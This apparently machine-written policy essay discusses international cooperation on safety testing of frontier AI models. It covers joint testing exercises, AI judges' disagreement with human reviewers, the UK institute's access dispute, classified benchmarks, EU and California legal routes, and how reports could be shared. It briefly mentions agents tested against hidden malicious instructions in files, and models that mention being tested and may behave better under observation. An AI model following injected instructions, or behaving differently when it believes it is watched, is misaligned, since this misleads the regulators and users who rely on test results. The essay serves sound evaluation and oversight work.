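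Under the scoring rule, if a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only by refusing. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, an agent that refused the whole request failed. A laboratory that counted every refusal as safe would have reported a higher pass rate from the same records.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the reviewers. With 23% disagreement, a model that human reviewers gave a pass rate of 57% could get anywhere from 34% to 80% from the judge, depending on whether the judge's errors were too strict or too lenient.

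Pass rates were also far lower than in the earlier exercise on conversation, where some had reached about 99%. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. Models may be less safe when they act than when they talk, but the two exercises can't be firmly compared because the models, tasks and topics also changed.

Britain led another part on hacking, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes ran the same public tests on two models. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time:

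- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, reduced one model's success and hardly affected the other's.
- Doubling the amount of text the models could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.
- Faults in the test computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed.

The last result is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse a safety finding, because a model with a broken tool can look less dangerous than it is, and the fault does not show in the final score. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, and stronger models would probably have done so.

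### Who could repeat the tests

An institute that takes part in an exercise may not be able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the documented roles of all ten members across the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and translated and annotated others, but no record shows it running a model.

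Canada has no documented runs either, so national income alone does not explain the pattern. Both countries may have agreed to this division of work. Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, so they can't tell whether either institute wanted a larger role or ran unreported tests.

The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but Singapore's institute had designed the scoring. State B would be in a similar position if it sent A test questions in its own language and received only a score. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. B would also need to keep the tests it helped write so that it could use them on the next model.

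The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the later two exercises. Those two therefore provide limited evidence about recognition, because most of the relevant developers are American. None of the three exercises led a government to accept another's finding about an unreleased frontier model, but they were not intended to do so.

### The latest round of cooperation

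The network changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator (Digital Watch, *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). The US testing centre contributed to its discussions, and NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, said it would advocate there for American interests and good measurement science. In January 2026 Korea and Singapore completed a joint test of whether AI agents leak data during routine office work (Werner, 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*).

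The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which covers automated tests graded by software or another AI model. Some of its advice would prevent the problems in the pilot: evaluators should keep complete records, use separate questions for tuning their instructions and for the final score, and check AI judges' grades against those given by people.

The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. Regulators would need most of these to decide on M. The network plans to work next on common problems in evaluation, particularly with agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

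### The dispute over British access

In August 2026 the British institute seemed the natural source of safety findings for other countries. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic first held the model back. Before GPT-5 was released in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, called its partnership with the US government "very robust".

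Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he also noted that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

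Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that this was American policy "with every new frontier model", and that the government wanted to secure US systems before its partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

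Reports differ on how closely the request and Anthropic's decision were connected. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to exclude the British testers. Mint says only that the company appeared to have followed it. Anthropic declined to comment, but enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the company's launch announcement had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. Government influence therefore seems likely, although none of these reports says when the request was made.

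On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position and that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. LBC, citing the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

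The American concern was reasonable, because a foreign institute that receives a very good hacking model also learns how to find weaknesses in American systems, perhaps before anyone has repaired them. But a short, fixed head start for the US testers would have removed much of that risk. The open-ended request left Britain unable to predict when it could start work, and any country that relied on British findings would have had the same problem.

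The reported reversal restored access for Britain's institute, but that access still depends on developers choosing to cooperate, and a foreign government can ask them to stop.

### Why a secret benchmark is hard to recognise

The National Security Agency's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a foreign regulator may learn only that a model is "covered", or nothing at all. It would not know how far the model exceeded the threshold, or whether its safeguards were on and what tools it had during testing. Even a close ally with access to these details might be unable to explain its own decision to a court or parliament without revealing them.

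Evaluators have good reasons to keep test questions secret. Developers may train on widely known questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model's score then improves more than its ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. Publishing a detailed set of hacking tasks could also help attackers.

But a government can keep the questions secret and still publish how the test works. The US standards agency, NIST, does something similar in a programme that tests models on data developers never see and reports results with common metrics (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). The programme began with science and public safety tasks, not dangerous abilities. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute also recommends openness about a test's purpose and method, with exceptions for sensitive material such as the questions.

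C could gain some trust in A's sealed test by comparing results. A might run the test on five models with published weights, and C could test the same five with its own methods. If the two rankings were random and independent, they would match only once in 120 times. Agreement would still be weaker evidence than this implies, because a generally stronger model tends to do better on almost any test. C would learn more from models that were unusually good or bad at hacking for their overall ability.

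### Openings in the law

**Foreign assessment bodies.** Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies from another country to do the work of notified bodies. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. An American or British body could then assess high-risk systems, such as certain biometric products. It could not certify M itself, because the Act has no such assessment for general-purpose models. Extending this route to frontier models would take new legislation as well as an agreement.

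The EU's Code of Practice leaves more room for foreign evidence. Companies that sign its safety chapter must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing their own models. Exceptions apply, for example, when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or when an early search finds nobody suitable. The Code's criteria for evaluators are expertise, information security and willingness to protect confidential information, and it does not require them to be European.

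METR or another American group could therefore test M once, and the developer could use the findings in its report to the EU's AI Office. NAAIMES notes that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to produce results that are valid for real use, which helps any regulator that receives them. Medicines regulators would call this reliance rather than recognition, because the AI Office can still disagree with the findings or ask for more.

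California's SB 53 comes closest to recognition, though it applies to incident reports rather than safety evaluations. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard counts as compliance with the state's reporting duties, and falling short of it breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying.

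This route does not cover evaluations, and a European reporting rule cannot qualify, but it could become useful soon. The federal AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. California could consider designating that rule if the federal government writes it down in enough detail.

The same design would also suit test results. Each state would keep its own law, name the foreign standards that satisfy it, punish failures to meet them and drop any standard that became too weak. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow it. SB 53 already makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks, so other governments can at least see whom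 to ask.

### Common standards or repeat tests

Common standards would spare developers preparing a different set of tests for every country. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, argues that this would also help new companies, for which the cost of many separate tests matters more. Support also extends beyond Western governments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, call for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". They assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

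However, it may be too early to standardise evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system of several agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from test results about anything beyond the test setting. If every institute adopted the same weak method, they would all miss the same problems.

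NAAIMES wants answers to be graded comparably in every case, but it lets evaluators vary the instructions and settings when they want to find out what a model can do. C could then grade M's attempts exactly as A did while giving M different tools. If M did better with C's tools, C would have discovered something about M that A had missed.

If regulators had to act on the highest score that any institute obtains, they would sometimes be acting on luck. Suppose M's true success rate at an attack is 30%, and three institutes each give it ten attempts. The chance that a particular institute sees six or more successes is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the three does is about 14%. A surprisingly high score is therefore a good reason to run more attempts before any regulator refuses M.

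C also doesn't have to repeat all of A's tests and can rerun a random sample instead. Suppose A's report covers 100 tasks and gives the wrong result for ten of them because of faulty grading or broken tools. If C reruns 20 tasks at random and would notice any error among them, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If it finds none, it can accept the rest with more confidence. Rerunning tasks checks whether A ran and graded them properly, but it can't show that A chose the right tasks or tried hard enough, so C should spend some of the time it saves on tests that A did not run.

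The balance should depend on how the model is released. For a hosted model similar to ones already in use, a sample like C's would often be enough. Before a developer publishes M's weights, a second team should make its own serious attempt to find dangerous abilities. Both states would have to give that team time and access, which the autumn dispute showed they can't take for granted.

### A report on model M that others could use

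B could do little with a report from A's institute that M "passed its cyber evaluation". B would learn far more if the institute reported that M, with its safeguards off, completed a named type of attack in 31 of 100 attempts, and that the true rate probably lies between 22% and 41%. The institute would also list the tools and computing power that M had.

| Part of the report | What it should contain | What B or C can do with it |
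|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code computed from the weights file, a record of the safeguards and the name of the host | Check that it is the model the developer wants to release |
| Threat | Who might cause the harm, how, and what result would have changed the conclusion | Decide whether the test answers its own question |
| Access | How long the evaluators had, what they could inspect and what the developer withheld | Judge how much a clean result is worth |
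| Effort and setup | Instructions, tools, spending limits and failed approaches | Try something different |
| Scoring | The rule, results with cheating counted in each way, and checks of AI judges in each language | Recalculate the score under its own law |
| Results | Number of attempts, range of uncertainty and faults in the test computers | Distinguish a real difference from chance |
| Test awareness | How often M mentioned a test, with results for those runs shown separately | Treat good behaviour with suitable caution |
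| Independence | Who paid the evaluators, and who could edit or block the report | Decide whether to seek another opinion |
| Validity | Languages not tested, and changes to M that would require new tests | Know when the report no longer applies |

The institute would need a public version that leaves out test questions and methods that could help an attacker, and a full version, with the complete records, for regulators that had agreed to protect them. B has no evaluators to read thousands of pages of records, but it could ask C's institute to check a sample.

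The report should leave the decision to each state. B might accept a 31% success rate for a hosted service whose customers must prove their identity, while C refuses M on the same evidence.

A would also have to promise beforehand that its government won't stop the institute from sharing the full report, except on narrow grounds and for a fixed time. Otherwise B could plan its whole review around a report it never receives.
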